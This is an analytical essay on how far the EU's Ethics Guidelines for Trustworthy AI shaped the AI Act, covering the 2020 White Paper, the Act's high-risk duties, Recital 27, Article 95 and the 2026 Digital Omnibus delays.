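Unlike Canada's directive, which binds only federal departments, the EU's AI Act also binds private companies. Stix bases her claim about the Ethics Guidelines on von der Leyen's 2019 political programme and the Commission's White Paper of February 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, two months after her paper came out, so the Act can be used to test her claim against later events.

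Stix calls the White Paper an initial proposal for a legislative framework, which makes it sound more settled than it was. The European Commission was consulting on options until May 2020. It had concluded only that a new law on AI "may be needed", and it listed duties that such a law "could" include. National governments and the European Parliament spent three years negotiating the 2021 proposal before the final text was ready for signature in June 2024.

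### What the White Paper took from the Guidelines

Stix writes that in the White Paper, the Commission based the duties for high-risk systems on the seven key requirements, which is mostly right. The Commission listed all seven when it described its earlier endorsement of the Guidelines. For the duties, it wrote that it was taking the Guidelines "into account", and it suggested six headings: training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and special rules for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, such as by their faces).

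Non-discrimination has no heading of its own but is covered under training data, where developers might have to use data that properly represent people of different genders and ethnicities. Accountability has no heading either, though the European Commission wanted records, checks before sale and access to the courts. Societal and environmental well-being got the weakest treatment. The Commission wrote in its introduction that AI's environmental impact needs due consideration throughout a system's life, but it didn't propose a corresponding duty.

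The White Paper resembles the Guidelines most closely on human oversight. It gives four examples: a person approves the rejection of a benefits claim before it takes effect, a person can review an automated credit card refusal afterwards, a driverless car has a stop button, and a driverless car is designed to stop when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable. The benefits example is a human in the loop and the stop button is a human on the loop, both of which the Commission had listed when it summarised the Guidelines.

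The White Paper also shows that the Commission learned from the pilot of the assessment list. The feedback indicated that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The White Paper includes all three among its suggested duties. Smuha had hoped in 2019 that the pilot would help legislators in this way. The result is good evidence for Stix, because a tool for practitioners had shown the Commission where the law had gaps. The pilot also provided part of the legal survey that she wants drafters to do at the start, but only after the group had published its Guidelines.

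### The seven requirements in the final Act

The AI Act bans a few practices, applies most of its rules to high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest alone. High-risk systems are either safety-related parts of products that already need checks, such as medical devices, or systems for specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and policing. Most duties fall on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, while deployers, the organisations that use it, have fewer.

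In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung summarise the high-risk articles and describe them as similar to the Guidelines. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, was a member of the expert group. The table compares the articles with the seven requirements. The binding provisions in the table apply only to high-risk systems, except for Article 50 and the provisions on complaints and fines.

| Key requirement | Binding provisions | What is voluntary or missing |
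|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can effectively oversee the system. Article 27: some deployers assess its effect on fundamental rights before use | Most private companies need not do the Article 27 assessment |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management. Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The Act asks for "appropriate" accuracy and gives no figure |
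| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and governance of data | Privacy stays mainly with existing data protection law |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: documentation, logs and information for deployers. Article 50: disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content | Article 13 informs deployers, not the people a system affects |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in the data | Diverse development teams and stakeholder participation (Article 95) |
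| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost nothing | Assessing and reducing environmental impact (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Article 17: a quality management system. Complaints to regulators, and fines | Effective redress, according to Smuha and Yeung |

Six of the seven principles therefore have a substantial binding counterpart in the Act. For the seventh, the Act mainly calls for technical standards on energy use and places few duties on companies, according to *Article 1*, a commentary by the SDI Alliance, which works on sustainable digital infrastructure.

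Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The White Paper proposed always treating recruitment software as high-risk, and the Act lists it as high-risk too. The company will have to train the software on suitable data, check for bias, keep logs, tell employers what the software can and cannot do, and design it so that a recruiter can oversee it. The Guidelines also cover how much energy the software uses and whether the people it affects had a say in its design. The Act leaves both to voluntary codes of conduct.

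The law also has a narrower reach than the Guidelines, which apply to AI systems generally. Some providers can avoid the high-risk duties even if their system is on the list, by concluding that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They have to justify this conclusion, and the Commission can challenge it.

### What the recitals say about the Guidelines

The Act cites the Guidelines by name in several of its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties on their own. According to Recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should take into account the Guidelines and a European declaration on digital rights.

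Another recital, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, is much longer. It begins by making the risk-based approach the basis for binding rules. It then recalls the Guidelines and explains the seven requirements one by one, but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". According to the recital, they should serve as a basis for codes of conduct, and companies, academics and standards bodies should consider them when developing good practice. The expert group had called them requirements because they were a step more concrete than its four principles, but the legislators reclassified them as principles.

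Article 95, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts the same idea into the body of the law. It requires the EU's AI Office and the member states to help organisations draw up voluntary codes. These can include elements of the Guidelines, as well as measures on environmental sustainability, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people.

Recital 27 is a very clear case of influence by Stix's test of matching wording, but in it the legislators also state that the seven principles are not binding. Much of the Guidelines' content appears in the binding rules of Articles 9 to 15. Someone who looked only for citations would find Recital 27 but miss most of the Guidelines' influence on those rules.

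### Parts of the Act with other origins

Article 5 bans, among other things, harmful manipulation, some kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. These bans do not come from the seven requirements. In its Policy Recommendations, the expert group had asked for a precautionary approach to "unacceptable" risks, but Smuha and Yeung point out that the White Paper ignored this and divided systems only into high-risk and the rest. The White Paper does mention a five-level scheme proposed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, with a complete ban at the top level. The April 2021 proposal included bans, and Parliament later secured more, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

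The expert group had dropped a list of red lines that included social scoring and biometric identification. Legislators banned both, at least in part, despite the softer wording of the Guidelines.

The rules for general-purpose AI models have a more obvious outside cause. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, notes that the first draft lacked these rules and that the EU added them because of the spread of generative AI, especially after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the models that pose the largest risks have further duties, such as adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

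### Whether the Guidelines made the difference

The Act could resemble the principles without having been influenced by them. Almost any law on risky products would require accuracy, records and instructions, and Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe Europe's product safety regime as the Act's core structure, a view Smuha shares. Human oversight also had a partial precedent in EU data protection law, which already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

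More direct evidence comes from the explanatory memorandum to the April 2021 proposal, where the Commission described the high-risk requirements as derived from the Ethics Guidelines and mentioned the pilot. The Commission had some reason to present its draft as the result of long consultation, but this is the drafters' own account of where the requirements came from, and it is consistent with the White Paper from a year earlier. It seems safe to conclude that the Guidelines shaped the content of the high-risk duties.

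It is much less clear that the principles were the reason for having a law at all. When the Commission set up the expert group in 2018, it was resisting calls for new legislation, partly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had only just taken effect. Smuha attributes the Commission's later decision to legislate to legal gaps the group pointed out, demands from civil society, and some companies' wish for legal certainty.

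The group argued for binding rules in its Policy Recommendations of June 2019, which it addressed to governments, rather than in the Guidelines, which it addressed to practitioners. It called for a risk-based approach and said public bodies should have to follow the Guidelines. It also said the Commission should consider rules for companies on traceability, checks before deployment, audits, effective redress and assessments of a system's effects on fundamental rights. These proposals resemble the AI Act more closely than anything in the Guidelines does. The most likely explanation is that the Recommendations helped make the case for legal duties and the Guidelines supplied much of the content of those duties.

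A few weeks later, von der Leyen promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI. Smuha and Yeung write that nobody will ever know whether the Recommendations were a catalyst. Stix cites von der Leyen's programme as evidence of the Guidelines' influence, but a general promise to legislate is weak evidence that any particular document had influence. After that promise, the Commission was going to propose something regardless of what the expert group had written.

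The Commission sponsored the group and also drafts EU laws, so officials looking for material would naturally start with a document that their own institution had ordered.

Stix offers no failed group for comparison, but the seven requirements can be compared with each other. The same people wrote all of them, put them through the same consultation and included questions about each in the pilot. The drafting procedure therefore cannot explain why human oversight became a legal duty while environmental impact was left to voluntary codes. The Act's narrow idea of risk probably explains more, since it covers health, safety and fundamental rights but not damage to the environment as such.

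Stix could answer that this supports her first pathway. If the group had surveyed EU law before drafting, it might have seen that the environmental requirement would need a different kind of law and could have recommended one.

Stix's own claims are also fairly modest, since she calls her procedure only a "prototype framework". She doesn't need to show that the Guidelines caused the AI Act, only that they were in a usable form when officials needed them, and they were. The White Paper came out about seven months after von der Leyen's promise, and in that time the Commission could draw on requirements that experts had debated and companies had tried out, which helped more than a bare list of values would have.

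I find this reply convincing, but it mainly supports the group's decisions to break principles down into requirements and to pilot questions about them. It offers much less support for diverse membership or repeated consultation, because the Commission could have borrowed the same text from a small committee that consulted nobody.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of the binding provisions in the table do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU fast-tracked to change the deadlines before they passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start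 dates as 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

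According to the regulation, the delay came from late technical standards and from member states that were slow to set up their supervisory and testing arrangements. The standards are needed to turn "appropriate" accuracy into something a provider can test. The delay fits Stix's third pathway well. She argues that principles stall when nobody supplies the means to carry them out, and the same happened here to a binding law.

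Other parts of the Act already apply. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and most of the disclosure duties in Article 50 since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also added bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. But it weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must now help their employees understand AI, without having to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

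### The paper's own influence

A limited search found copies and notices of Stix's paper, but no study that applies or tests her procedure and no sign that the paper influenced the AI Act. One notice is a summary by Stix on the Commission's AI Alliance platform, where officials could easily have come across it. But the paper came out only two months before the Commission's proposal, so the published version is unlikely to have changed the first draft. Drafting the Code of Practice later involved the kind of repeated consultation she recommends, but this doesn't show that its organisers had read her paper.
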